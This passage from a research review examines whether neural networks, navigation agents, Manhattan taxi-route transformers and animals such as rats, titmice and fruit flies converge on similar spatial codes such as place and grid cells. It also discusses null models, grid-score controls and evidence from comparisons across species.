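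The location error is a fraction of the area's width, so an error of 0.05 in an arena 2 m wide would be 10 cm. Always guessing the centre gives an average error of about 0.4. With 30% of the locations used for fitting, all the networks, including those with random weights, did far better than guessing on all three measures. Trained VGG-16 did better than its untrained version, and its middle and later layers mostly did better than the early ones.

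This test is easier than it sounds because the views from neighbouring locations look much alike. When 30% of the locations are available for fitting, about 94% of the test locations away from the edge are right next to at least one of them.

Luo and colleagues also classified single units by criteria from neuroscience and earlier modelling work:

- A place unit needs a firing field that covers at least 10 pixels of its rate map and at most half of the environment.
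- For head direction, they drew an arrow for each of the 24 headings, as long as the unit's average activity at that heading, and averaged the arrows. A unit that responds equally to all headings gets an average of zero, because opposite arrows cancel.
- For borders, they compared the activity near each wall with the activity in the centre. A unit qualifies if its score for the best wall is above 0.5.

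Many units in the trained networks passed, and so did units in the networks with random weights. Most responded to more than one thing, very often to both place and heading.

A small example shows why random weights are enough to produce place fields. A wide-angle camera moves along a straight track with 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11, and a lamp one step beyond each end. A lamp's apparent width is 1 divided by its distance. At position 5 the lamps are 6 and 7 steps away, so their widths add up to 0.31, while at position 0 they add up to 1.08. A unit that subtracts both widths from 0.35, and outputs zero if the result is negative, is active only at positions 4 to 7. It has a place field in the middle of the track, although its only inputs are the lamps' widths. A large network with random weights contains many such combinations.

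The decoding results have the same explanation. In this room, the view more or less determines the camera's position, so position can be decoded from the network's activity unless the network discards that information. The network therefore carries the same information about position as the brain does, without having learned anything.

In a final experiment, Luo and colleagues removed the units with the strongest place, direction or border tuning and fitted new decoders to the remaining ones. Decoding errors hardly rose even when they removed a large share of the units, and removing random units had about the same effect. Removing the units to which the original decoder had given the most weight increased the errors more, but some spatial information remained.

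They conclude that spatial cell types may be inevitable in any sufficiently complex system and superfluous for spatial cognition. The experiments support the first claim better than the second. Fitting a new decoder after each removal of units measures how redundant the information is. These networks don't use position for anything, so no unit could have been essential. Removing units from a path-integrating network is a better test, because that network has a spatial task it can fail.

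### The reviewers and the null model

eLife published the preprint *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* with three reviews, and called the findings important but the direct evidence incomplete. The reviewers raised several objections that matter for the comparison with brains.

Luo and colleagues looked for place, border and head-direction tuning but not grid tuning, so we can't tell from their networks how often it appears by chance.

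The units' tuning also differed from that of real cells. Place units whose firing didn't depend on heading were a small minority, whereas many real hippocampal cells depend on heading weakly or not at all, and the examples shown were more weakly tuned than real place cells. A reviewer thought the border units looked like detectors for a wall seen from a particular angle, while real border cells keep firing when the wall's appearance changes. The head-direction units' firing also varied with position, which is barely true of the cells recorded by Taube, Muller and Ranck. When an experimenter moves a landmark, the preferred directions of real head-direction cells all rotate together, even for cells that fire when the animal faces away from the landmark, which wouldn't happen if the cells were independent detectors of visual features.

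A third objection is that real spatial cells keep working in the dark. These networks' output depends only on the current picture, which in darkness would be black everywhere, so each unit would respond the same way at every position.

The reviewers also wanted a quantitative comparison with recordings. One argued that strong claims about the brain require showing that real cells do no better than the control, not just that a control exists. Others doubted that the result would generalize, since the walls of this room had distinctive patterns and rats see much less sharply than these networks do.

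Luo and colleagues trained only the decoders on position, and they classified units without using one. So a reviewer seems to have been mistaken in suspecting that training on spatial errors had turned the networks into navigation systems.

In their provisional reply, Luo and colleagues say they meant the networks as a null model, a system with no spatial purpose against which researchers should test any claim about a special cell type. They say the critics misread the networks as a model of the brain. They planned further experiments, including tests in different environments and with images blurred to imitate a rodent's eyesight. eLife still listed the preprint as unrevised in December 2025, and no revised version seems to have appeared since.

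The reply is partly right. Units in a random network can also pass a test for place cells, so reporting only that some units in a network pass has almost no value. But this null model fails most of the tests that real place cells pass, so it doesn't make real place cells superfluous. The tests it fails can still serve as evidence, and the null model helps to identify them.

### Place-like tuning is cheap

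A better null model, published by Franzius and colleagues in 2007, produces sharper fields that don't depend on heading, still without any training on position. The network extracts whatever changes most slowly in a virtual rat's view. Its only input was colour pictures of 40 by 320 pixels, and it has no memory, so it can't path-integrate. Yet when the rat turned its head quickly, most of the network's output units had a single firing field and responded the same way at every heading.

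This network also weakens two of the reviewers' other objections. One was that rats see poorly, but the results stayed similar with smaller or grey pictures and got worse only below a few hundred pixels. The other was that the heading dependence of real place cells varies with the animal's behaviour. But on a narrow track, where the virtual rat seldom turned around midway, most of the units shown fired in only one running direction, as most place cells do in real rats on such tracks.

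A simple ratio explains why the rat's turning speed determines which kind of unit develops. Let $v_{\text{rel}}$ be the turning speed, in full circles per second, divided by the running speed, in room widths per second. In a square room, the slowest pattern that depends on heading and the slowest one that depends on position then have mean squared rates of change in the ratio

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{heading}}}{\Delta_{\text{position}}}=4\,v_{\text{rel}}^2$$

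Franzius and colleagues obtained place units with $v_{\text{rel}}=32$, where heading patterns change about 4,100 times as fast as position patterns by this measure. They obtained head-direction units with $v_{\text{rel}}=0.08$, where the ratio is about 0.026.

Other objectives also lead to place fields. *Time Makes Space* (2024) describes a network that learns to encode a continuous stream of sensory experience, and measures its units by their spatial information. The usual definition is

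$$I=\sum_i p_i\,\frac{\lambda_i}{\bar\lambda}\,\log_2\frac{\lambda_i}{\bar\lambda}$$

where $p_i$ is the fraction of time the animal spends in patch $i$ of the floor, $\lambda_i$ the unit's rate there and $\bar\lambda$ its average rate. A unit that fires evenly over half the floor, which is about the largest field that Luo and colleagues accepted, scores 1. A unit that fires in only one thirty-second of the floor scores 5. With typical settings, about 10% of the network's hidden units were active, and about 80% of those scored above 5, compared with an average of 0.29 for the inputs.

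Place fields also appear consistently, unlike grids. In the predictive network of Wang and colleagues, the number of place-like units hardly changed across random starting points, while the number of grid-like units varied widely. This fits theoretical work by Dorrell and Whittington, who describe several quite different measures of a good position code that all have place cells as the best solution.

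One reason may be that a place field requires little. *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?* suggests that a place cell may signal that the animal recognises where it is, for example by the door, without representing how the door relates to the window. If someone moves the door without the animal noticing, the field moves with it. On this view, place cells are a bit like cells that recognise objects, so similar units in object-recognition networks would be unsurprising.

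Single fields, independence from heading and accurate decoding are therefore weak evidence that a network has converged on the brain's code. Remapping between rooms that look different is probably weak evidence too. An image network with fixed weights would have unrelated fields in the new room because the views are different, and its old fields would return when it was shown the old views again.

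A match with the brain would be meaningful evidence only if visual input alone couldn't explain it. One example is a field that stays in place in the dark while the animal moves around, which requires the system to remember its position and update it. Another is a population of head-direction units that keep their relative directions when a landmark moves, including units whose preferred views don't contain the landmark. Path-integrating networks can pass the first test, since they receive no images, but they were trained to track position.

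### Smoothed noise and grid scores

Grid cells have a more unusual firing pattern than place cells, so finding a similar pattern in an artificial agent should be stronger evidence of convergence. But the strength of that evidence depends on how researchers detect grids, and random blobs of activity can get surprisingly high values on the usual grid score.

Sorscher and colleagues measured the grid scores of random maps. They made each map by giving every spatial frequency up to 0.0625 cycles per pixel a random strength, adding up the resulting waves, and cutting out a piece of 40 by 40 pixels. The shortest wave is 16 pixels long, so it fits across the map only two and a half times, and the map contains just a few blobs. Three or four blobs can easily form a nearly equilateral triangle by chance, which produces a high grid score.

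The grid-like units of Banino and colleagues did not outscore these noise maps. Their network may have navigated well, but its grid scores are no evidence that it had converged on the rat's code, because such a match is about as likely without convergence as with it. Showing only the best examples makes this hard to notice. If 5% of noise maps pass some threshold, a layer of 512 units with such maps will contain about 26 that pass, enough to fill a figure with convincing pictures.

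Smoothed noise is a minimum standard, and it may be too low for some networks. A centre-surround target favours waves of a single wavelength. Random mixtures of such waves have fairly evenly spaced blobs, so they may well score higher than noise containing all wavelengths. A fairer control for these networks would use random waves of only that wavelength. Scoring higher than this control would show that a network's units are hexagonal and not just evenly spaced.

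Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, looked for grids in a task without physical space. They arranged pictures of digits and everyday objects on a plane so that similar pictures lay close together, and trained a network to report each picture's position as the activity of 256 simulated place cells. The units' maps showed scattered spots but no typical hexagonal grids. Li and colleagues still interpret this as support for grid cells as a universal code, but that interpretation is hard to accept. The result is more useful as a baseline, because no lattice appeared even though the task had a two-dimensional plane and a place-cell target.

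Their other experiments show that the hexagons can depend on training settings. In a navigation network similar to that of Banino and colleagues, hexagons appeared only when they used small training steps and strictly limited the size of the error signal. With larger steps, the grids became square. They also report grid-like maps in a network without memory that located itself from single images, but they report no comparison of these maps with noise.

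Periodic units are not especially rare. The second-to-last layer of the slow-feature network also had regular patterns, but they were rectangular, like the room. A hexagonal lattice in a square room is therefore better evidence of resemblance than periodic activity alone, as long as the network wasn't trained on a target that favours hexagonal patterns.

Dorrell and Whittington list four properties that a theory of grid cells should explain, and other systems produce some of them much more easily than others. Hexagonal tuning is the easiest to produce, since it doesn't even require path integration. An aligned module is stronger evidence of convergence, and several aligned modules are stronger still. Conjunctive cells, the fourth property, would be the strongest evidence, because trained networks seem to path-integrate without them. This ranking assumes that nobody searched for the property.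 Schaeffer and colleagues' model with several aligned modules combined requirements from earlier work on grid cells, so its rare result is weaker evidence than if it had been unexpected.

Dorrell and Whittington mention a hand-built model by Samsonovich and McNaughton that nobody could have adjusted to fit grid cells, because it was published in 1997, eight years before anyone reported them. The model had to track position over an unlimited floor with a limited number of neurons, so it reused the same neurons at regular intervals, which implied that each would fire on a lattice. The lattice was square, whereas that of grid cells is hexagonal. Even so, this partial success supports the claim that path integration with few neurons favours periodic codes, and it does so more strongly than a perfect hexagon from a network that someone selected for its hexagons.

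## Whether agents trained to navigate form maps

Most of the path-integrating networks described so far learned from targets that referred to position, while the image-recognition networks didn't need position for their task. Agents that learn from rewards are in between, because they have to reach a destination but their training doesn't specify how to represent their position. Richens and colleagues showed that a competent agent's policy implies a world model, but their result doesn't establish whether the agent keeps a map in memory or what such a map looks like.

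### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents in computer models of several hundred real buildings. The agents could sense only their own movement. Each run started at a random spot, with a goal such as 5 m north and 2 m west of the start. The agents could step 25 cm forward, turn by 10° or stop. They earned a reward for shortening the walking distance to the goal, and a bonus for stopping within 20 cm of it. Their memory was an LSTM with no map-like parts.

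The agents did not have to path-integrate, though, because the simulator added up their movements without error and gave them their position and heading relative to the start at every step. They did have to discover the building's layout, which they could do only by bumping into things.

In 18 buildings they had never visited, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of runs. Their routes averaged 62.9% efficiency, which is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, with failures counted as zero. An agent that simply heads for the goal and follows the wall whenever something is in the way scores only 46%, even when an oracle chooses the better direction at each wall. Trained agents limited to the current observation almost never reached the goal, and performance improved with longer memory up to about the last 1,000 steps, or 89 m of walking.

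To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues took an agent's final memory after it had reached the goal and loaded it into a second agent, which they sent from the same start to the same goal. The second agent scored 85% for efficiency. It left out the first agent's loops and sometimes took shortcuts across floor that the first had never crossed. It did equally well going from the goal back to the start, so the memory was more than a list of turns to repeat.

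The controls reduce the size of this effect but make it more convincing. A second agent that started with an empty memory scored about 72%, so roughly 13 points of the improvement came from the transplant. The comparison also excludes runs that the first agent failed, which favours every second agent. In another control, the researchers moved an LSTM with random weights along the trained agent's path and gave its memory to the second agent. This memory was no better than an empty one, even though Luo and colleagues found that random image networks can carry a good deal of information about position.

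Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network, a decoder, to use the agent's final memory to draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 m of its path. They scored each plan by dividing the area where the predicted and true free floor overlap by the total area that either covers. If each covers 20 square metres and they share 10, the score is 10/30, or 33%. Plans from trained agents' memories scored 32.5% on average, and those from random memories scored 12.5%. The decoder had learned what houses look like, so when an agent had followed one wall of a corridor, the decoder could add the opposite wall. But it had the same advantage with the random memories, so the difference between the two scores must come from the agents' training.

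The researchers were less accurate at recovering an agent's past positions from its memory for detours than for the useful parts of the route. This fits the shared constraints view, because the map seems to keep what the agent needs for its goal.

Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan test with agents that had a depth camera, and found no clear evidence that training had produced a map. The trained memories did slightly worse than the random ones on overlap (40.1% against 42.9%), but better on a measure that gives free and blocked areas equal weight (61.8% against 53.1%). They suspect that blindness made the problem hard enough to rule out simpler solutions. An agent that sees a doorway may not need to remember its position, or may remember only which rooms connect.

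Wijmans and colleagues compare their result to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar organs, and suggest that mapping may be a natural solution to navigation. The results from the blind agents support this idea about what memory stores, but the researchers didn't look for grid cells and left open whether such agents use them.

### An agent with a grid network inside it

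An earlier DeepMind agent did have grid-like units, but these didn't develop from learning to reach goals. Banino, Kumaran and colleagues (2018) explain in *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents* that they first trained a network to localise itself and then combined it with a larger network that learned from rewards.

In the combined agent from *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*, the grid network still learned to reproduce simulated place cells and head-direction cells. It received noisy velocity signals and, 5% of the time, an estimate of its place and heading from a vision module. A second LSTM chose the actions. It received the grid network's current activity and a copy of that activity from the last time the agent reached the goal. So the designers supplied a spatial code and a memory of the goal in that code, and the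 agent had to learn how to use them.

Once the agent had found the goal, it usually took a direct route there from new starting points. When the researchers replaced the stored goal activity with activity from another location, the agent went to that location and circled it. In mazes with several rooms, it earned more reward than a human expert, agents given a place code, and agents given no spatial code. It was also the only one of these agents that coped well in a much larger maze, and the only one that reliably took new shortcuts.

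These results show that the supplied code was useful, but they don't show that its hexagonal pattern mattered. The researchers compared each unit in the agent's grid layer with shuffled versions of its firing fields and classed 21.4% as grid-like, but the units of the original path-integrating network failed the comparison with smoothed noise. Silencing the most grid-like units in the stored goal activity hurt the agent's performance more than silencing others, which suggests that those units carried useful information. But this might have been because they had several well-separated fields rather than because those fields formed a lattice. A better control would be an agent whose units have smoothed noise as their rate maps. If it found shortcuts equally well, lattices would not be necessary for finding them.

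### What the agents and world models of 2025 learned

Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025), in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, compared two kinds of memory in an agent that used visual input to find an invisible reward in a virtual maze. The agent was an actor-critic, meaning that one output chose actions and another estimated how much reward to expect. A fixed image network processed the agent's view, and a trainable layer reduced the result to 16 features, each active only about 2.5% of the time.

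Each feature then activated its own chain of 71 units. The wiring of a chain is fixed:

$$x_{t+1}=Sx_t+Ju_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the activity of the chain's units, $u_t$ is the feature's activity, $J$ feeds the feature's activity into the first eight units, and $S$ passes each unit's activity to the next unit. The chain records when the agent last saw something. The researchers built in this memory, but the agent learned which features to extract and how to act on the chains' activity.

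With sparse features, the agent with chains reached the goal in 86% of episodes, compared with 56% for an agent with an LSTM of similar size instead. With dense features, the LSTM agent did better, reaching the goal in 93% of episodes, compared with 71% for the agent with chains.

Units in the chain agent developed place fields, which shifted after the reward moved. The chains partly explain these fields. Suppose a landmark on the 12-position track is visible only from position 2, and the agent always walks right, one position per step. A unit that becomes active four steps after the sighting will then have a place field at position 6, although nothing at position 6 activates it. If the agent's routes vary, units late in the chain will be active in more places, and Lin and colleagues did find that these units had broader fields. The agent also used its spatial units. Scrambling the output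 weights of the 32 most spatially informative units in the layer after the chains lowered the success rate by only 4.9% but made the average route more than two and a half times as long. Scrambling those of the 32 least informative units did no harm.

The LSTM agent with dense features was the most successful of the four, but its units had no localized fields, which suggests that competence does not by itself lead to brain-like tuning. Place fields were instead associated with sparse activity and a chain-like memory, both of which Lin and colleagues modeled on the hippocampus.

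In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), several agents search a maze together and send each other short messages. They learn by predictive coding, which here means reducing their errors in predicting their own futures and their partners'. The researchers designed separate modules for path integration, drawing maps from camera images and modelling a partner, as well as a method for choosing what to send. The agents learned the codes inside these modules and the content of the messages. When the researchers cut the message size from 128 bits per step to 4, the success rate fell from 73.5% to 64.4% for these agents and from 67.6% to 28.6% for agents that broadcast everything.

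Some units fired according to where the partner was, like the "social place cells" that neuroscientists have found in the hippocampus. Others responded to the agent's own position, or to both. Silencing 20 units tuned to the distance between the two agents worsened predictions of that distance more than silencing random units did. But the module receives the partner's state as an input and is trained to predict the partner, so one would expect some of its units to respond to the partner's position. Training did separate the information into fairly distinct types of unit.

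Fang and colleagues also report hexagonal units in the path integrator, an LSTM that predicts the agent's future pose (its position and heading) from its velocity. They describe this as learning without explicit spatial supervision, but the pose the network is trained to predict is itself spatial. They argue that the network masters the task by forming grids, because grid scores rose as errors fell during training. Anything that changes steadily during training would show the same correlation. Mapping also got worse without the path integrator, but removing it takes away the agent's whole estimate of its position, however the units are tuned.

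The world model of Peng, Dong and Wu (2025), in *Vector Quantization in the Brain*, has grid-like codes by design. It contains several continuous attractor networks, each a torus with one bump of activity, and the researchers specified by hand how each action moves the bumps. An encoder and a decoder, which the model learns, link the bumps to images. Given a sequence of images and the actions $a$ between them, the encoder turns the images into a sequence of codes $s$. For each torus, the model then finds the starting bump $e_i$ for which

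$$\lVert s_{1:n}-(e_i\oplus a_{1:n-1})\rVert$$

is smallest, where $\oplus$ means moving the bump by each action in turn. If the torus were a ring with 12 positions and the actions were right, right and left, one candidate would be 5, 6, 7, 6 and another 8, 9, 10, 9. To predict further ahead, the model keeps moving the bumps and decodes an image at each step. To plan, it repeatedly picks the action that brings the bumps closer to their positions for the goal image.

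Peng and colleagues report that their model makes better long-range predictions than models that compress images first and then learn how they change. This suggests that a code with the same update rule everywhere is useful to an artificial system, even for street photographs. The result isn't evidence of convergence, because the designers chose the torus, the bumps and the movements, and the model learned only which views belong to which bumps.

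The network of Wang and colleagues is still the better example of prediction alone leading to grid-like units. They also found that connecting a network that develops grid cells to one that develops place cells did not produce both types together, so a system that has a use for both codes doesn't necessarily develop them.

### Good routes from an incoherent map

Success at finding routes can be misleading evidence of what a system has learned. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi journeys through Manhattan. Each journey was a sequence of an origin, a destination and the turns between them, such as north or south-west, and the transformers learned to predict the next turn. The training data did not include the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One transformer learned from shortest routes,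 another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

All the trained transformers did well on the usual tests of whether a model has learned a city's layout. Almost all their top-ranked turns were legal. A linear decoder could identify the current intersection in at least 91% of cases, compared with 10% for an untrained transformer. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination.

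Vafa and colleagues argue that such tests are too easy. They give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a player who chooses columns at random without looking at the board makes legal moves more than 99% of the time. One of the stricter tests Vafa and colleagues propose checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, as a model with a coherent map should. On this test, where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. Another test checks whether a model distinguishes different situations by the continuations it allows. The random-walk model did this almost perfectly, and the other two did badly.

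The researchers then tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, they drew a map from correct routes corrupted with random errors at the same rate, and it was much closer to Manhattan's actual street map.

The researchers tested the models with detours, in which they replaced a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 51% of the time when the researchers overrode three quarters of its turns.

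### A faithful map and unreliable localization

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, changed the interpretation of one of these results by examining the random-walk transformer's internal activity and finding an accurate map in it. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activity over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a direction in the space of activity patterns. Using these directions, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new journeys. A weighted sum also predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections it had not been fitted on, explaining 98.8% of the variance, compared with 53.4% for a model with random weights.

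To check that the model uses these directions, the researchers changed them. While the taxi was at an intersection next to its destination, they subtracted that intersection's direction and added the direction of another intersection, from which a different turn would reach the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model then chose the correct turn for the new intersection. When they used the directions of randomly chosen intersections instead, it chose that turn in 8% of cases. The model also represented streets. When the researchers activated the model's representation of an intersection and fed in a legal turn, activity for the correct next intersection rose most for 76.6% of streets.

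Beckmann and colleagues attribute the errors to poor localization rather than a faulty map: the model misidentifies its position on the map. It stores more than 4,500 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. On long journeys, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and noise can activate the signal for a different one. Such situations were rare in training. The model then makes a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the current one.

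This is also a reason to doubt the test with two routes to the same intersection. In all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed, the model had located itself correctly after both routes. The errors arose during the continuations. When they made the continuations longer by moving the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

The explanation is persuasive but incomplete, because strengthening the correct intersection's signal throughout a journey raised success in the researchers' detour test only from 63% to 72%. Vafa and colleagues' practical warning still applies, since a model that can't reliably use a good map isn't a good navigator.

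Their verdict also holds up much better for the models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17.1% in the one with simulated traffic, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk model by the same measure. (Vafa and colleagues' figure of 91% is an average over cases, so it may give more weight to frequently visited intersections.) However, both models had learned a "goal compass", a circular pattern of activity that follows the direction of the destination. This compass and some knowledge of common turns may be enough to produce good routes until a detour leads the taxi onto unfamiliar streets.

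The traffic model and the large random-walk model have the same architecture, so their different maps must come from training. The random walks contained nearly three times as much data, which may account for some of the difference. But predicting a random walk also requires a model to account for every legal turn at an intersection, while predicting shortest routes requires only the turns that drivers take. This fits the argument that harder tasks have fewer solutions. It is also consistent with the theorem about competent agents, which does not apply to a model that fails as soon as its goals change.

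### Readable positions and uncommon grids

Sorted by level of match, the results look like this. A dash means that there is no clear result for that level.

| System | Content | Geometry | Unit tuning | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind agents | Layout of the building | – | Units that detect collisions; no test for grids | – |
| DeepMind's agent | Position; distance and direction of the goal | – | Grid-like, but see the comparison with noise | Compares current and goal activity, both supplied |
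| Maze agent with chains | Position | Similarity falls with distance | Place fields | Chains, built in |
| Maze agent with LSTM, dense features | Enough to find the goal | Depends strongly on direction | No place fields | – |
| Communicating agents | Own and partner's position | – | Place-like, partner and some grid-like units | – |
| World model with attractors | Views at each position | Built in | Built in | Built in |
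| Taxi model, random walks | Intersections and streets | Mainly by legal turns, less by distance | – | Running position estimate and goal compass |

Position seems to be readable in most of these systems, but few have grid-like units. Readable position is limited evidence of shared content, because the blind agents received their position as an input and DeepMind's grid network was trained on simulated place cells. The floor plans in the blind agents' memories and the streets in the taxi model are better evidence, because nobody supplied either and random weights gave much poorer results in both studies.

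The taxi model also shows that two systems can encode the same information with very different geometry. It represents intersections as similar mainly when they allow the same turns, so its representations of two ordinary crossings at opposite ends of Manhattan may be more alike than those of a crossing and the dead end beside it. A place code would instead group neighbouring intersections. The model's arrangement is useful because confusing two intersections with the same legal turns does no immediate harm.

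Nobody seems to have published a search for grid cells in larger agents that learned only from rewards, so we can't tell from the lack of reports how common they are there. The blind agents would not be a fair test anyway. They receive their exact position, so they have no need for grid codes if, as Dorrell and Whittington argue, these codes are best for updating position from movement.

The weaker form of convergence, which covers only content, fits most of these results but needs a further condition. The agents with depth cameras navigated very well without a clearly decodable floor plan, and the shortest-route model found its way without much of a street map. Agents apparently learn a map when their task requires one and their senses or habits can't replace it. Supporters of shared constraints would say the same, but only convergence predicts that sighted agents will eventually form a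 map as they grow and learn more tasks, even where vision is enough for each task. Researchers could repeat the floor-plan test on such agents, and switch off the camera halfway through a journey to see whether the agents can use what they remember.

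## Whether different animals share the same spatial codes

Comparing animal species tests convergence in a way that trained agents can't, because nobody chose a bat's readout target or the nonlinearity of its neurons. If distantly related species have the same spatial code, a modeler's choices can't explain it. But related animals may share a code only because their common ancestor had it.

### Grid cells in mammals

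All clear reports of a hexagonal lattice seem to come from mammals. The review *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* lists grid cells in rats, mice, bats, non-human primates and humans, but the evidence is more direct for some of these species than for others.

| Animal | What researchers measured | Main finding on flat surfaces or screens |
|---|---|---|
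| Rats and mice | Single neurons during foraging | Hexagonal lattices |
| Bats | Single neurons during crawling | Hexagonal lattices |
| Monkeys | Single neurons during picture viewing | Lattices of gaze positions |
| Humans | Mostly brain scans, some single neurons | A six-fold signal, some grid-like neurons |
| Titmice | Single neurons during foraging | Place cells, and cells with several scattered fields |
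| Larval zebrafish | Single neurons during swimming | Place-like cells |
| Fruit flies | Single neurons and their connections | A ring-shaped heading circuit |

Even in rodents, grid cells are a small minority. In nine mice that explored an open arena, 103 of 1,881 entorhinal neurons (5.5%) qualified as grid cells, according to *Task-anchored grid cell firing is selectively associated with successful path integration-dependent behaviour*. In the best-known primate study, by Killian and colleagues, monkeys sat still and looked at pictures. Their grid cells fired in the same lattice pattern as those of rats, but the pattern mapped where the monkey was looking in the picture instead of where a rat is on the floor.

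The human evidence comes mostly from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue. Each block contains many thousands of neurons. Since the cells in a grid module are shifted copies of one another, their summed activity is nearly the same everywhere and shows no lattice. Researchers therefore look at the direction of movement $\theta$ and test whether the signal follows

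$$s(\theta)=a+b\cos\bigl(6(\theta-\phi)\bigr)$$

where $\phi$ is the orientation of the supposed lattice. If $\phi$ is 10°, the signal peaks at 10°, 70°, 130° and so on, and is lowest halfway between. Many grid cells with a common orientation could produce this rhythm, but it says nothing about their spacing or whether they are shifted copies. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* notes that researchers often call such signals "grid cell-like representations", which is suitably cautious. The rhythm also appears in two frontal regions of the human brain, whereas nobody has recorded grid cells outside the entorhinal cortex in rodents. Either people use grid codes more widely than rats do, or the signal sometimes has another source. Recordings from single neurons in epilepsy patients are more direct, but there are far fewer of them.

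All these animals inherited an entorhinal cortex from a common ancestor, which greatly weakens the case for convergence. Suppose grid cells had a 10% chance of evolving by accident. If five groups of mammals had evolved them independently, the chance that all five did so by accident would be 1 in 100,000. But if their common ancestor already had grid cells and passed them on, a single accident would explain all five cases, and the chance would be 10%.

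Even if bats and rats inherited grid cells from a common ancestor, comparing them is still informative, because animals can lose traits they no longer use. Bats and rats move and sense the world very differently, yet both have kept grid cells, so the code is probably useful to both. However, the code could be a by-product of how the entorhinal cortex develops, which would make it hard to lose even if another code worked better.

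### Birds without a lattice

Birds are a better test because they have evolved separately from mammals for 300 million years, according to an event page from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, and have no layered cortex. In *Neural representations of space in the hippocampus of a food-caching bird*, Payne, Lynch and Aronov (2021) recorded from tufted titmice, which depend heavily on spatial memory to find the food they hide in many places. They found place cells, which were more common in some parts of the hippocampus than in others, as in rodents. In a species that doesn't store food, fewer neurons had spatial firing, and they carried less information about position.

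About a third of the titmouse place cells fired regardless of the bird's heading. Payne and colleagues took this as a sign that visual input couldn't fully explain the cells, but the slow-feature network of Franzius and colleagues weakens that inference because it developed such cells from pictures alone. Common descent could also explain why birds and mammals both have place cells, since their hippocampi derive from the same ancestral structure. *Spatial cognition and the avian hippocampus*, which adds barn owls to the list of birds with place cells, suggests that the mechanisms for spatial coding are ancestral. Yang and colleagues (2024) reported place-like cells in larval zebrafish, but common descent could explain these too. Place fields are also so easy to produce that many kinds of learner would be expected to have them.

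The difference between the two bird species is more informative, because it suggests that need affects how much of a spatial code an animal has. A later result suggests that the senses matter too. The Transmitter's *Gazing at a location from afar activates place cells in chickadees* reports that 62% of nearly 2,000 neurons in chickadees, another food-storing species, were place cells, and that looking at a place from a distance could activate them. Many cells in the marmoset hippocampus also respond to what the animal is facing. Chickadees and marmosets both rely on sharp daylight vision, so this resemblance fits the shared constraints view.

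*An entorhinal-like region in food-caching birds* (Applegate, Gutnichenko and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a search for grid cells in birds. The team first injected the hippocampus of chickadees with dyes that travel backwards along nerve fibres. The largest source of input to the hippocampus was a region right beside it, which also receives hippocampal output. This region's connections form parallel bands, much like those of the rat's entorhinal cortex. The team then mounted small microscopes on the heads of four titmice and recorded 1,270 cells in the part of the region that corresponds to where rats have grid cells.

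In the birds' entorhinal-like region, 258 of the 405 spatial cells (64%) had more than one field, whereas most spatial cells in the hippocampus had only one. Another 21% were border cells, which fire near the walls. No cell passed the standard test for a hexagonal pattern, even though the birds moved mostly on a flat floor. Applegate and colleagues call some cells "grid-like" because their fields were more evenly spaced than chance would produce.

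So birds and mammals share the general arrangement of the circuit and several cell types, but apparently not the lattice. The titmouse may lack a lattice because this region encodes position mainly from what the bird sees. Dorrell and Whittington calculated that scattered fields can be the best code for a system that doesn't path-integrate. If so, the titmouse's fields should become unreliable in darkness, where a rat's grid cells keep firing in a lattice. The partly regular spacing of the titmouse's fields is harder to explain this way.

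Few researchers have looked for lattices in other birds. *Neural Substrates of Homing Pigeon Spatial Navigation* (Hough, 2022) groups "pattern, grid, and boundary cells" as one type of response in pigeons, but the label alone doesn't show that any of these cells fire in a hexagonal pattern. There seem to be no later reports of hexagonal grid cells in a bird, fish or reptile.

### The heading circuit of the fruit fly

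The fruit fly offers much stronger evidence of convergence than any of these vertebrates. Flies and mammals last shared a common ancestor more than half a billion years ago, and flies have neither a hippocampus nor an entorhinal cortex. Yet a fly tracks its heading with a circuit that theorists first proposed for mammals.

This circuit is the ring attractor, which theorists proposed in the 1990s. In it, turning pushes a bump of activity around a ring of neurons. Dorrell and Whittington consider work by Kim and colleagues in the fruit fly the most beautiful confirmation of such circuits. In 2017, Kim and colleagues used light to create an artificial bump elsewhere on the ring. The new bump replaced the natural one, and the circuit then maintained it and moved it around as usual. This kind of intervention reveals far more about mechanism than tuning curves do, because it shows that the circuit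 itself holds the activity in place.

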